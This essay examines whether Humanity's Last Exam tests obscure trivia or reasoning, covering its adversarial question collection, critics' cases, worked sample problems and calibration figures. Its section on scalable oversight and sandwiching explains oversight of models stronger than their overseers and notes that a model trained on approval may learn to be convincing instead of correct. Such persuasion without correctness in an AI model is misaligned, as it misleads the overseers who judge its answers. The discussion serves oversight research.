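# Is Humanity's Last Exam obscure trivia? What questions written to defeat AI models can show about overseeing better reasoners

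## How the questions were collected, and why oversight researchers want hard questions

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions that researchers use to measure what AI models can do. Specialists in more than a hundred academic subjects wrote its 2,500 public questions. Two San Francisco organisations built it and released it in early 2025: the Center for AI Safety, which researches the risks of AI, and Scale AI, which sells data and testing services to AI developers.

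The organizers wanted a harder exam because scores on existing ones had become too high to distinguish between models, a problem researchers call saturation. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the set, notes that leading models were scoring above 90% on MMLU, a popular test that also spans many academic subjects. In Scale AI's launch announcement, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, recalled that the best model scored under 10% on his own set of competition mathematics problems in 2021, and that scores passed 90% within three years.

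In January 2026 *Nature* published a revised version of the paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), under the names of the two organisations and a consortium of contributors. It reports that mathematics accounts for 41% of the questions, biology and medicine for 11%, computer science and AI for 10%, and the humanities and social sciences together for 9%. About a quarter of the questions are multiple-choice, with at least five options. The rest are exact-match, meaning the model must produce a specific short answer such as a number or a name. One sample question asks how many paired tendons are supported by a small bone in a hummingbird's tail muscles. Another describes the rules of a random process on a graph and asks for which classes of graph the process always settles into a uniform distribution.

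The builders made the exam hard through adversarial collection, asking people to write questions that current AI models get wrong. Critics say this method rewards obscure facts over reasoning.

### From 70,000 attempts to 2,500 questions

Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries contributed questions. Most were professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. Each submitted a question with its answer, a written explanation of the solution, the subject, and their name and affiliation. The contributor's answer became the answer key, which a grader uses to mark every response.

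The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. They also offered co-authorship of the paper to anyone with an accepted question, and listed contributors by how many of their questions were accepted, so the incentives rewarded quantity as well as quality.

Before human review, each question went through a model filter, in which software gave it to a panel of leading models and rejected it if too many answered correctly. Questions with images went to four models that can read images: OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Text-only questions went to those four and to o1-mini and o1-preview, two OpenAI models that handle only text. An exact-match question passed only if every model got it wrong, while a multiple-choice question could pass with one correct answer, to allow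 for a lucky guess. GPT-4o marked each response against the answer key.

Phan and colleagues state this rule in their appendix, but their main text requires the models to do worse on average than random guessing on multiple-choice questions. The two rules usually give the same result, but not always. With five options, random guessing is right 20% of the time. One correct answer among six models is about 17%, which passes both rules, but one among four is 25%, which passes only the appendix's. The *Nature* version keeps both wordings. The appendix describes the actual submission process, so it is probably the better guide to what the software did.

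The organisers logged over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions got past the models, fewer than one for every five attempts. It isn't clear how many of the 70,000 were fresh questions. Phan and colleagues call them "attempts", while Scale AI calls them "trial questions" in its announcement, and some were presumably second tries at a question that a model had just answered. In their rules, the organisers encouraged question writers to change a question if a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, for example by changing the number of answer choices.

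Human reviewers then checked the questions because, as Phan and colleagues write, a question that merely stumps models might be "adversarial to models without testing advanced knowledge". According to Scale AI's leaderboard page for the benchmark, *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the reviewers came from Outlier, a platform that Scale AI runs, and all held a graduate degree in their field. In the first round, each question received one to three reviews, with scores from 0 ("discard") to 5 ("top-notch"), and its author could revise it in response. About 6,000 candidates remained after that, according to the diagram in the *Nature* version. In the second round, the organisers and reviewers whose earlier work had stood out graded the remaining questions on a new rubric and approved the final set.

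The set then shrank from 3,000 questions at launch, according to Scale AI's announcement, to 2,700 public ones before the last round of cleaning, according to its leaderboard page. Until 21 March 2025, the organisers paid outsiders who reported serious errors. They also ran models with and without web search. When a model got a question right only with search, a person checked the question and removed it if the answer was easy to find. The organisers replaced some of the discarded questions from a backup pool and finalised the public set at 2,500 on 3 April 2025. They keep another set private so they can tell whether a model has merely become familiar with the public questions.

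### What the rules allowed

The rules for contributors required questions to be "non-searchable". But in the second-round rubric, "found online" means only found with a simple search, and research papers, journals and books are allowed. A question about a fact that appears in a single old monograph could therefore qualify if a quick search would not find it.

According to the rules, questions typically require graduate-level expertise or test knowledge of highly specific topics, such as "precise historical details, trivia, local customs". A question could therefore qualify by being specific, without requiring advanced training. The instructions to reviewers also list trivia among the acceptable fields and allow "a handful" of film and television trivia and riddles, though they ask in general for questions that take a high level of human intelligence to work out.

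The academic bar was flexible too. Reviewers were told that questions should usually be at graduate level or above, but that a question below that level could be acceptable if the model failed it. Under the second-round rubric, "graduate level" is less strict outside science, technology, engineering and mathematics, where a question is fine as long as it is challenging and interesting. In those cases the model filter partly replaced an academic standard. But the same rubric has a low grade for easy questions that models got wrong, and reviewers were told to give that grade to any question that is hard only because it needs a long calculation or running code. Reviewers could therefore mark down at least some of what the critics object to, though the rubric doesn't show how often they did.

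Reviewers did not have to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes. They were instructed to check whether the answer made sense as a possible response, and were told that a review takes three to five minutes on average. That is enough time to read a research-level algebra problem and perhaps skim the rationale. The accuracy of the answer key therefore depended heavily on the person who wrote it, and Phan and colleagues give the time limit as their reason for paying outsiders to find errors. The organisers also had auditors work through samples of questions. Such audits yield an expert disagreement rate, the share of audited questions on which expert reviewers do not accept the answer key, and for HLE it was far from zero.

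Most of this survived peer review. The *Nature* version keeps the demand for non-searchable questions and the phrase about trivia and local customs, almost word for word. It still says that reviewers were not expected to verify each solution in full, but the main text no longer mentions five minutes, and the rubrics are in the supplementary information. It also drops the original paper's description of HLE as the final academic benchmark of its kind.

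### What can make a question hard

The model filter records that a model failed a question, but not why. Models fail for several quite different reasons, and much of the argument about HLE depends on how common each one is.

A recall-bound question becomes easy once the solver has the one or few facts they were missing. For example, a question might ask which founder's mark is on the largest bell of an imaginary parish church. The foundry stamped its bells with a wheel until 1790 and with a wheel and a star from then on, and the parish bought this bell new in 1803. These facts make the answer obvious, and reasoning can't replace them.

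A reasoning-bound question stays hard after the solver has every fact it needs. An example is counting the ways to colour the twelve edges of a cube with three colours so that no face has four edges of the same colour, where two colourings count as one if a rotation turns the first into the second. That description defines the problem completely, and most of the work remains even if the solver is also given Burnside's lemma, the standard theorem for counting arrangements up to symmetry.

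Which of these labels fits a question depends on who is answering it. The parish historian finds the bell question easy, and a good combinatorialist may solve the cube problem quickly. The labels also suggest a test, which is to supply the missing facts and see whether the question is still hard. The test is difficult to apply because it isn't always clear what counts as a fact. Someone who gives the solver of the cube problem a half-finished count as a "fact" has also done some of the reasoning for them.

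The answer to a convention-dependent question depends on an unstated choice between reasonable definitions, standard values or schools of thought. For example, the number of natural numbers up to 100 that are perfect squares is ten if the natural numbers start at 1, but eleven if they start at 0, as many logicians and computer scientists define them. An exact-match answer key accepts only one of these answers, so a model that uses the other convention is marked wrong even though it made no mistake.

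Critics also complain about "gotcha" questions, which are hard because of misleading wording or a technicality. An example would be a puzzle that opens with the time the first of two trains left, spends four lines on their speeds, and then asks when the first train left.

### Scalable oversight and sandwiching

Scalable oversight means methods for supervising AI systems on work that the supervisor could not do or fully check unaided. Much of today's training and testing relies on someone who can tell good output from bad, such as a person comparing two summaries or a programmer running the code. This fails when the output is a forty-page proof in a field the person never studied. Worse, a model that learns from that person's approval may learn to be convincing instead of correct. Researchers have proposed ways to help the overseer, meaning the person or weaker model that must judge the stronger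 system's answer. A second model might criticise the first one's work, two models might argue opposite sides, or the overseer might split the task into pieces small enough to check. Testing these methods requires measuring how often the overseer's verdict is right.

Sandwiching is an experiment that tests an oversight method by having people oversee a model that knows more than they do, while experts who know more than both mark the result. For example, people with no medical training might use a chatbot to answer difficult clinical questions. They can question the chatbot however they like, or use whichever oversight method is being tested, but they can't ask a doctor. Doctors then mark the answers. If people do much better with the method than without it, and come close to what the doctors would have said, that is some evidence that the method works. Researchers hope it would also work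 when the model is better than every available expert and nobody can mark the answers.

Both kinds of work need questions that the overseer cannot answer but that someone can mark. If the overseer already knows the answer, the experiment measures the overseer's own competence and the method adds nothing. If nobody can mark the result, researchers can't tell a sound verdict from a confident mistake. Questions that meet both conditions are surprisingly hard to find, especially when the overseer is itself a capable model that does well on ordinary exams. HLE was built to measure models, but it looks like a good source of them. Hardly anyone could answer more than a small part of it unaided, and each question comes with a key and a written solution. In a sandwiching experiment, the key would stand in for the experts, so the five-minute rule matters here too. If the key is wrong, an overseer who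 correctly rejects the keyed answer loses marks.

The reason the overseer is stuck also matters. With a knowledge gap, the overseer lacks facts that the model has, and supplying them would close the gap. If a model says that the bell carries a wheel and a star, the overseer can settle the matter by checking the parish accounts and the foundry's records. With a reasoning gap, the overseer has the same facts as the model but cannot find or follow the argument. No document settles the count for the cube, so the overseer has to go through the model's solution trace, its written working from question to answer, and look for a wrong step. The concern about overseeing better reasoners is mainly about reasoning gaps, and an exam made up of questions like the one about the bell would be a poor way to study them.

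## The case that the questions reward obscure knowledge

Critics usually complain that much of HLE is obscure trivia, but this complaint combines at least three separate charges. The first is that the questions ask for niche facts, which a solver either knows or doesn't. The second is that the answers rest on conventions peculiar to whoever wrote the question. The third is that they are trick questions, or "gotchas".

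### Who says what

Niels Rogge, a machine-learning engineer, criticised the exam for testing niche facts when it came out. According to The Decoder's news report on the launch, *Frontier models fail hard at "Humanity's Last Exam"*, he suggested that memorising obscure facts is less valuable than developing practical capabilities. The report only paraphrases him, and the paraphrase presupposes that HLE tests memory for obscure facts.

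In *Asking Good Questions Is Harder Than Giving Great Answers*, Cohen (2025), who has a PhD in history, describes taking the history section, which then had 16 of the exam's 3,000 questions. He got one right, with some help from the multiple-choice format. Four of the 16 were about naval battles, and he says he knows little about the displacement of warships. His score is weak evidence that the questions are obscure, since a historian of the modern era would presumably fail a good exam on medieval China too. The warship questions are stronger evidence, because a historian can't work out a ship's tonnage through historical judgement. But the section made up only about half of one percent of the exam.

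It is harder to find a critic who makes the charge about conventions. *A Human-Centered Critique of the Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark*, an essay in the newsletter Evaluating Evaluations, comes closest. It raises the question of whose knowledge defines the "frontier", and suggests that the exam may favour the perspectives and linguistic nuances of English-speaking, Western universities. That worry is about the contributors as a group, whereas the conventions charge is about an unstated choice by one question's author.

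*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* includes a sample question that shows how such a choice can matter. It asks for every closed syllable (one that ends in a consonant sound) in a verse of Psalm 104 in Hebrew. The answer depends on how medieval readers pronounced the text, particularly a sign called the shewa, which can stand for a very short vowel or for none. A student with an introductory grammar might well divide the words differently from a specialist. The question's author saw this problem and named four scholars whose research the solver should follow, so the charge is fair only against questions written with less care.

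The complaint that the benchmark relies on trick questions comes mainly from FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for searching the scientific literature. Its audit of 321 chemistry and biology questions found that published research contradicts around 30% of the official answers (Ríos, 2025). FutureHouse also complained that many questions were adversarial "gotchas" that confused even the question writers and evaluators, until the questions "lost all meaning". Metacelsus commented in *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*, an online discussion of the audit, that the writers had apparently optimised for gotchas "rather than actually deep questions".

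Others make the charge more tentatively. *A Human-Centered Critique* asks whether the prize money encouraged questions that are "hard for hardness' sake", perhaps convoluted or built like trick questions, but doesn't say how many there are. Cohen found some of the history questions overcomplicated, with long narratives that he thought were meant to confuse a model by "flooding its memory with countless opaque terms".

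### Objections to exams in general

Several well-known criticisms of HLE would still apply if it contained no trivia. For example, Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University and a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, objects to static tests. The Decoder paraphrases him as arguing that the essence of humanity is the ability to evolve and take on previously unimaginable questions, which a static test can't capture.

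Riemer and Peter (2026), in *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'*, published by the University of Sydney, print the same sentence as a direct quotation from Kambhampati, though the wording may be the news report's. They open with three of the exam's odder sample questions, on a Palmyrene inscription from a Roman tombstone, the hummingbird bone and the Hebrew syllables. They go on to argue that no exam of this kind measures machine intelligence, rather than that the questions are trivia.

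The critics give three reasons. First, the bar exam predicts who will make a competent lawyer because the understanding people need to pass also helps them do the job, and the critics see no such transfer in a language model. Second, they hold that human intelligence comes before language, while a language model has only language. Third, they say developers tune their models to do well on leaderboards, so rising scores show only improvement at the kinds of questions the exam contains.

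The lawyer comparison is a good reason not to read an HLE score as a measure of general intelligence, and the exam's builders also warn against that reading. The claim about language is philosophical, and no exam result could settle it. Only the point about leaderboards bears on obscurity, though Riemer and Peter don't draw the connection. A developer can cram for an exam more easily if it is full of facts, because a model can memorise a fact without getting better at anything else.

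The Decoder quotes two more people who object that taking an exam is different from doing the work. Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI, would rather know how well a model could do an intern's job. Kevin Zhou of UC Berkeley sees "a big gulf" between taking an exam and being a practising physicist. Both could be right even if the exam consisted entirely of hard reasoning.

### The hummingbird's tail

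The hummingbird question best fits the charge that the exam rewards niche facts. It concerns a sesamoid, a small bone inside a tendon, like the kneecap. Hummingbirds have one on each side of the tail, in the tendon sheet of the *depressor caudae*, a muscle that pulls the tail down. The question gives the bone's exact position and asks how many paired tendons it supports.

The answer is in a single paragraph of *Introduction to the Skeleton of Hummingbirds* (Zusi, 2013), a 94-page monograph. Zusi explains that tendons of the *depressor caudae* bend sharply upward at the bone, on their way to the four outer pairs of tail feathers. A tendon from another muscle, the *caudofemoralis*, attaches to the edge of the bone before turning towards the outermost feather. Zusi gives the total in brackets as five paired tendons. The exam question repeats seventeen consecutive words of this description, so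 its author very probably worked from the passage, and the answer marked correct is presumably five.

A solver who has read the paragraph has nothing left to infer. If the solver had only the anatomy and not Zusi's total, reaching five would require adding four and one and deciding that a bone "supports" a tendon that attaches to its edge. The second step is a small matter of convention, and a careful reader could reasonably answer four.

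Without the paragraph, or one of the few earlier studies that Zusi cites, a solver would have to dissect a hummingbird. General anatomy only suggests a guess. Hummingbirds normally have ten tail feathers, in five pairs, so a solver might suppose that each pair has its own tendon and answer five. That reasoning would be wrong, since in Zusi's account the innermost pair gets none of these tendons and the outermost pair gets two, but the grader would still mark the answer correct.

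The same paragraph could have supported a better question. Zusi explains that the bone steadies the tendons where they change direction, and that hummingbirds often lower their tails rapidly and repeatedly when they shift position at a flower. Asking how a hovering bird would cope without the bone would test some mechanical reasoning. But HLE requires short answers that software can check, and a number of tendons is much easier to mark than an explanation.

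### The rarest noble gas in 2002

Another question is which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter. The listed answer is oganesson.

Six noble gases occur in nature, all in the last column of the periodic table: helium, neon, argon, krypton, xenon and radon. Most chemists would probably answer radon, which is radioactive and decays within days. Below radon is element 118, which physicists make by firing one kind of nucleus at another. A team at Dubna in Russia first produced it in 2002, and it was named oganesson in 2016. A solver who connects the year in the question with the Dubna experiment can see that the author wants oganesson, of which the Earth then held about one atom.

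FutureHouse objected that only five atoms of oganesson have ever been made and that nobody has measured its properties. It may be neither a gas nor noble, since predictions suggest that it would be a solid and some chemists argue that it is too reactive to count as noble. FutureHouse also cited peer-reviewed papers, including some from 2002, that list the Earth's noble gases and don't treat oganesson as terrestrial matter.

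The word "rarest" is also a problem. An atom of oganesson lasts less than a millisecond, so there was none on Earth for almost all of 2002. If a substance with zero abundance can be the rarest, then oganesson was also the rarest in 2001, before anyone had made it, and the clue has no bearing on the answer.

FutureHouse called the question trivia, and Metacelsus chose it as an example of a gotcha. Both descriptions fit, and the question is also convention-dependent. A solver who was told when physicists first made element 118 could easily find the intended answer, but that answer is defensible only if "noble gas" means any element in that column and "terrestrial matter" includes atoms that existed for a moment in an accelerator. Without the misleading phrasing, the question would be ordinary trivia asking for the name of the synthetic element in the noble gas column.

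This fault is worse than the hummingbird question's. Someone who knows hummingbird anatomy well will get that question right, but a geochemist who studies the Earth's noble gases will probably answer radon and be marked wrong.

### Difficulty at the price of realism

Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UQ*, make a broader argument. They built a rival benchmark from 500 questions that people had posted on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and that nobody there had answered. In their view, exam-style benchmarks are often "made artificially difficult with limited real-world value", and they count HLE among the exams. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

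1. A useful benchmark is both difficult for leading models and realistic, meaning that its questions resemble those people naturally ask and that the answers have some value in the real world.
2. The answer to an exam question is known in advance, so the question doesn't come from anyone's need to find out.
3. Models improve quickly, so exam writers must keep raising the difficulty deliberately.
4. Deliberately raising the difficulty often moves the questions away from what users ask.
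5. Exams therefore tend to gain difficulty by giving up realism.

The second premise is weaker than it looks. Somebody already knows the answer to most of what people ask chatbots. A nurse's question about an unusual drug interaction is realistic even though a pharmacologist could answer it at once. An exam is artificial because the person asking already knows the answer, but other people may still need the question answered. The fourth premise is plausible for HLE, but Nie and colleagues don't measure the shift when they introduce it.

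UQ also selects against models, so its method is less different than the contrast suggests. One language model attempted each candidate question, a second estimated how likely the answer was to be correct, and UQ dropped questions with an average estimate above 40%. The main difference is that somebody wanted the answers to UQ's questions before the selection began.

Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't show that HLE is trivia, because a question can be both realistic and obscure. Some of UQ's science-fiction questions ask for the title of a book from part of its plot. People want to know that, but answering is almost pure recall. Hardly anyone would ask a chatbot HLE's question about a random process on a graph, yet answering it takes reasoning. Nie and colleagues also used HLE themselves, because they needed hard questions with known answers to test their automatic answer-checkers.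 They drew 500 at random from its text-only questions, after removing the multiple-choice ones, and justified this by saying that HLE resembles their own set in difficulty and diversity.

### What the critics would have to show

Most of the case so far rests on hand-picked examples. The builders chose the hummingbird question to illustrate the exam's range, and FutureHouse found the oganesson question while looking for faults in the exam's chemistry and biology questions. Neither example shows how common such questions are.

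The mix of subjects makes it difficult to extend the charge to the whole exam. According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions*, biology, medicine, chemistry, the humanities, the social sciences and a mixed "other" category make up 36% of the questions. Even if all of those depended on recall, critics would still have to find a good deal of trivia in mathematics, physics, computer science and engineering to show that most of HLE is trivia.

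One of the critics' own examples is evidence against their case, because solving it takes school geometry and a clear picture of the shape, but no niche fact. *A Human-Centered Critique* quotes a problem about the largest sphere that fits in a package shaped like a quarter of a sphere, 250 cm across. The largest sphere touches both flat walls and the curved wall. If its radius is *r*, its centre is *r* from each flat wall and *r*√2 from the centre of the full sphere. The curved wall is 125 cm from the centre of the full sphere, so *r* + *r*√2 = 125. The largest diameter, rounded down to the hundredth of a centimetre as the problem specifies, is 103.55 cm.

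Critics could start with a random sample across all subjects and have several people independently sort the questions by what makes them hard. *A Human-Centered Critique* similarly suggests using the question writers' solutions to identify the skills each question tests, such as recall, deduction or spatial reasoning. That would help, though a solution shows how the writer reached the answer and may not reveal where a model went wrong.

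Experiments would be more convincing, and each charge needs a different one. Researchers could test the charge about niche facts by supplying the missing facts and running the models again. They could test the charge about conventions by giving the bare question to several specialists separately and seeing whether they split between defensible answers. They could test the charge about catches by rewording the question plainly, without changing the answer, and running the models again.

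To establish that the exam rewards obscure knowledge, critics would have to show that models score higher mainly by correctly answering more of the questions that depend on recall. Even if half the questions were trivia, the exam might still rank models by how well they reason, as long as the models all did about equally well on the trivia.

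## The case for the questions

HLE's rules openly allow some trivia, so its defenders only have to show that the exam mostly measures something worth measuring. The easiest place to start is the mix of subjects.

### Mathematics, a graph and a folding molecule

Phan and colleagues write that they emphasised mathematics, which makes up 41% of the set, to test deep reasoning useful across academic fields. Two of the sample questions show that other subjects can require reasoning too. Both appear without solutions, but a patient reader can work out the answers.

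The computer science sample is about a random process on a graph. Two tokens start on neighbouring vertices. At each step, a coin toss decides which token moves, and that token jumps to a random neighbour of the other token, possibly the vertex it just left. The solver must determine in which of five classes of graph the process always settles into a unique long-run pattern where every placement of the tokens is equally likely.

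Suppose one token stays on a vertex with *d* neighbours while the other jumps from *v* to *w*. That jump has probability 1/2 × 1/*d*, and so does the jump back, because the first token's vertex hasn't changed. Every move is therefore as likely as its reverse, so if all placements are equally likely at the start, they remain so on any graph. The process also can't be periodic, since a token can land where it already was.

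The last step is to check whether the tokens can get from any placement to any other. They can't if the graph is in separate pieces or if it is bipartite, meaning that its vertices form two sides and every edge runs from one side to the other. A moving token always lands next to the token that stayed, so in a bipartite graph it never leaves its own side. A connected graph that isn't bipartite contains a loop of odd length, which the tokens can use to swap places. On a triangle with corners *x*, *y* and *z*, the swap takes three moves, from (*x*, *y*) to (*z*, *y*) to (*z*, *x*) to (*y*, *x*). The answer is the class of connected non-bipartite graphs.

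This question tests reasoning rather than recall, and a half-remembered fact can mislead a solver. An ordinary random walk visits each vertex in proportion to its number of neighbours, so a solver might assume that every vertex needs the same number of neighbours and wrongly choose the regular graphs. But a solver who recalls only that ordinary random walks settle into a stable distribution on connected non-bipartite graphs could pick the correct answer without noticing that the process in the question is different.

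The chemistry sample shows a molecule with seven double bonds that turns into endiandric acid B methyl ester when heated. The solver is told that this takes three steps. The first two are electrocyclisations, in which a chain of alternating double and single bonds closes into a ring, and the last is a cycloaddition, in which two groups of atoms join to form a ring. The solver must say how many electrons take part in each electrocyclisation, which way the ends of the chain twist, and how many atoms each group contributes to the cycloaddition.

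The Woodward–Hoffmann rules, which every organic chemist learns, determine which way the ends of the molecule turn as a ring closes. In a heated reaction, the ends turn the same way (conrotatory) if the number of participating electrons is a multiple of four, and opposite ways (disrotatory) if it is two more than a multiple of four. The first closure involves four double bonds, which hold eight electrons, so it is conrotatory. It leaves an eight-membered ring with three double bonds. Those hold six electrons, so the second closure is disrotatory. The last step is a Diels–Alder reaction, which joins a group of four atoms to a group of two. The answer is [8π]-con, [6π]-dis and [4+2].

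This example supports the case for the questions less strongly. The solver has to find the right bonds in a drawing and keep track of them, but anyone who knows the rules and which bonds react first only has to count. The cascade is also famous among organic chemists because K. C. Nicolaou's group used it to make the endiandric acids in 1982, so a well-read student might remember it.

Critics can therefore reply that a subject label doesn't show what makes a question hard. Physics is a good place to check, because people think of it as a reasoning subject. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of how well models judge solutions to physics problems, started with HLE's 144 text-only, exact-match physics questions. It removed by hand those that didn't need several steps of physical reasoning, such as questions about the exponents of particular terms in little-known theories. That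 left 99 questions, or 69%. This result supports the defence more than the critics, although it is one team's judgement about one subject. Still, nearly a third of the questions failed a fairly basic test of reasoning.

### Knowledge from the laboratory

Expertise depends partly on knowledge, so a test of expert ability should include some questions that require it. A chemist who has run a reaction fifty times, for example, knows which impurity ruins it, and a newcomer could not work that out on the first day, however clever.

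Phan and colleagues, who built the exam, make a version of this argument. They say they deliberately included questions based on contributors' own hands-on experiments, to test knowledge that isn't readily indexed online. Their rules also accept unpublished research. On this view, a question can look obscure to outsiders because few people have done the work. The builders add that reviewers sometimes needed a decades-old paper, or a concept their colleagues had missed, to confirm that an answer was right.

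The defence has a serious drawback. Phan and colleagues concede that outside reviewers often find this kind of knowledge hard to verify, yet in their abstract they describe the solutions as "unambiguous and easily verifiable". Perhaps they only mean that software can easily compare a response with the answer key. But if the evidence for the key is in one contributor's notebook, nobody else can tell whether a model that gives a different answer is wrong or the key is. The defence also doesn't apply to the hummingbird question, whose answer came from a published monograph.

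### What quiz writers know about obscure questions

A question about something obscure can still be a good test question. In *What Question Answering can Learn from Trivia Nerds*, Boyd-Graber and Börschinger (2019) argue that building a benchmark with a leaderboard is much like running a trivia tournament. The paper predates HLE by years, so it isn't a defense of it, but it gives the best available account of what makes a trivia question good. They concede that trivia questions are artificial, but no more so than those in a university final.

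Their main requirement is that a question separate stronger players from weaker ones. A question that everyone gets right can't do that, and neither can one that everyone gets wrong. The useful ones lie in between, ideally where a player has about an even chance. In their simulation, a test made up entirely of useful questions needs 2,500 of them, which happens to be HLE's size, to pick the better of two systems 95% of the time. If three-quarters of the questions are too easy, too hard or wrongly marked, they say the test needs 15,000. (Their formula counts only the useful questions, which would imply 10,000.)

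HLE's model filter ensures that the questions are difficult, but they also need to distinguish between models. At launch, the best model scored 13.4% and the worst 2.7%, so most questions were beyond every model and did nothing to rank them. Phan and colleagues warn against reading much into small changes in scores near zero. The exam has become more useful for ranking as models have improved. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of AI models, listed Claude Fable 5 at 55.5% and Claude Opus 5 at 54.9%. Scores near half are encouraging, but they could also occur if every model answered the same half of the questions correctly and missed the rest. The 0.6-point gap between these two models is also too small to separate them on 2,500 questions.

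Good trivia also needs an answer that players can defend and opponents can't reasonably dispute. Quiz writers mention likely wrong answers to rule them out, and they list acceptable variants. Tournaments let players protest. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger describe a contestant on the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* who called a surgeon's fibre-optic instrument an "endoscope". The expected answer was more specific, but a panel of judges ruled that "endoscope" was also correct.

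HLE's rules require much of this, including a single objective answer, an explanation of any non-standard jargon, and a date on questions about law. Outsiders could also report errors until March 2025, which worked a little like a protest. But that period is over, and the instructions to the model that marks responses forbid it to "argue for any answer different" from the key. Phan and colleagues also say that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option, which is a weaker standard than one correct answer.

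The builders' own sample mathematics question needed correcting. It asks for the number of "natural cotransformations" between two objects in higher category theory, a very abstract branch of algebra. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* adds a sentence specifying how to model those objects, which the original version lacked. In physics, *The Answer Is Not the Argument* reports that 16 of its 99 questions had incorrect or physically impossible answer keys. Its researchers later dropped 11 more questions while labelling solutions, some because they were ill-posed. Three of those described imaginary universes whose rules were too vague to determine an answer.

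The quiz community's best idea is to reward deeper knowledge. In Quizbowl, a competition for American school and university teams, a moderator reads out a long question, and players may interrupt to answer. The question opens with clues that take real understanding and ends with ones that most players know. Players who know the subject well answer early, so a single question can distinguish several levels of knowledge. An HLE question usually has only one level, so a solver who understands nearly all of a problem but answers wrongly gets the same zero as one who understands none of it.

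Boyd-Graber and Börschinger suggest that other benchmarks could borrow the idea by offering each question in several versions, from difficult to easy. They point out that this would also show what makes a question answerable. For HLE, each easier version would supply one more of the missing facts.

Critics can fairly say that HLE shares the subject matter of good trivia but not much of the craft. Tournament organisers play-test their questions and spend the most effort on those likely to decide the winner. HLE's reviewers could approve a question that only its author had solved, and its builders couldn't know which questions would decide the ranking, because the models had failed nearly all of them. But craft wouldn't fix everything. *Quizbowl* (2019), a paper on the quiz format as a test for machines, reports that even experienced quiz writers find it hard to write questions that require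 several linked steps of reasoning.

### Do models know when they don't know?

Obscurity may even be an advantage for testing whether a model signals low confidence when it is likely to be wrong. Hardly anyone would mind if a model couldn't give the number of tendons a hummingbird's tail bone supports, but it would be more worrying if the model made up a number and reported 95% confidence, especially for an overseer who has to decide which answers to check. Scale AI ranks models by accuracy but stresses that calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, is important too.

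Each model is prompted to state its confidence in every answer, and the calibration error measures how far that confidence is from the model's actual accuracy. The standard method groups answers by stated confidence and finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group. It then squares the gaps, averages them weighted by group size, and takes the square root. A model that always states 90% confidence and is right 10% of the time has an error of 80 percentage points.

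At launch, calibration errors ranged from 73% for DeepSeek-R1 to 89% for GPT-4o. They have since fallen. A March 2026 version of Wikipedia's article on the exam lists 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 49% for GPT-5 Pro and 46% for Claude Opus 4.6. Some of the drop may reflect better self-knowledge, but part of it comes simply from models answering more questions correctly. If a model is always 95% sure, its calibration error falls whenever it gets more answers right, even if it is no better at noticing when it is wrong.

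A model's average confidence can't exceed its accuracy plus its calibration error. The last column of the table gives this upper limit, which allows a rough check.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (%) | Ceiling on average confidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7 | 89 | 92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6 | 72 | 94 |
| GPT-5 | 25.3 | 50 | 75 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4 | 46 | 80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9 | 50 | 96 |

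Between the two Gemini models, calibration error fell by 22 points while accuracy rose by 24, so the newer model could have been just as confident as the older one. GPT-5 was only slightly more accurate than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its error was 22 points lower, so it was probably less confident. Scale AI's leaderboard of August 2025 has an even sharper contrast, between Gemini 2.5 Pro and a model that scored 20.3% with an error of only 34%. These last two comparisons show that calibration measures something that accuracy doesn't.

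The launch figures still exaggerate the models' overconfidence because of how the builders chose the questions. Imagine a perfectly calibrated model that is 90% sure of its answers to 1,000 candidate questions and gets 900 right. The model filter removes those 900, leaving 100 on which the model is 90% confident and always wrong, so it looks overconfident. Four of the eight models in the launch results had served in the filter, and their calibration errors averaged 86%. The other four averaged about 81%, so the effect on the filter's own models can't fully explain the high errors. But models often share blind spots, so the filter may have raised the other four's errors too. A fair measurement would need questions chosen without regard to whether models had failed them.

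Wrong answer keys also add to the apparent overconfidence. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a project to check and correct the exam, tested Gemini 3 Pro on the exam before and after correcting it. On the full set, the model's calibration error fell from 56% to 49%. On the revised questions, it fell from 74% to 45%, while accuracy rose from 19% to 49%. If the corrections are sound, much of the model's apparent overconfidence on those questions was confidence in correct answers.

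### How much the builders claimed

A simpler defence is that critics are attacking claims the builders never made. The builders added human review because stumping models doesn't necessarily make a question good, and they wrote that high accuracy alone would not suggest autonomous research ability or artificial general intelligence. In the *Nature* version, they add that they hope the exam will speed the move to more open-ended tests.

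These caveats answer critics who object that passing an exam isn't the same as doing the work. The exam's name was less modest, and so was Phan and colleagues' view that models could plausibly pass 50% by the end of 2025. That date was somewhat too early. Riemer and Peter give the top score in January 2026 as 38.3%, and models passed 50% within the following eight months.

But a modest claim about research ability doesn't answer the charge that HLE is trivia. Both versions of the paper call HLE a focused measure of "technical knowledge and reasoning", and a single score can't show how much of each a model has. If one model learned 200 more obscure facts and another learned to solve 200 more hard problems, their scores could rise by the same eight points.

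## Does keeping only the questions that models fail cause the drift?

HLE's mix of knowledge and reasoning depends on which questions contributors wrote and which of those the models failed. If a model reasons fairly well but has gaps in its knowledge, an exam made up of questions it failed will include many that fall in those gaps, even if hardly any contributor set out to write trivia. A simple calculation shows when this happens and how large the effect can be.

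### How selection changes the mix

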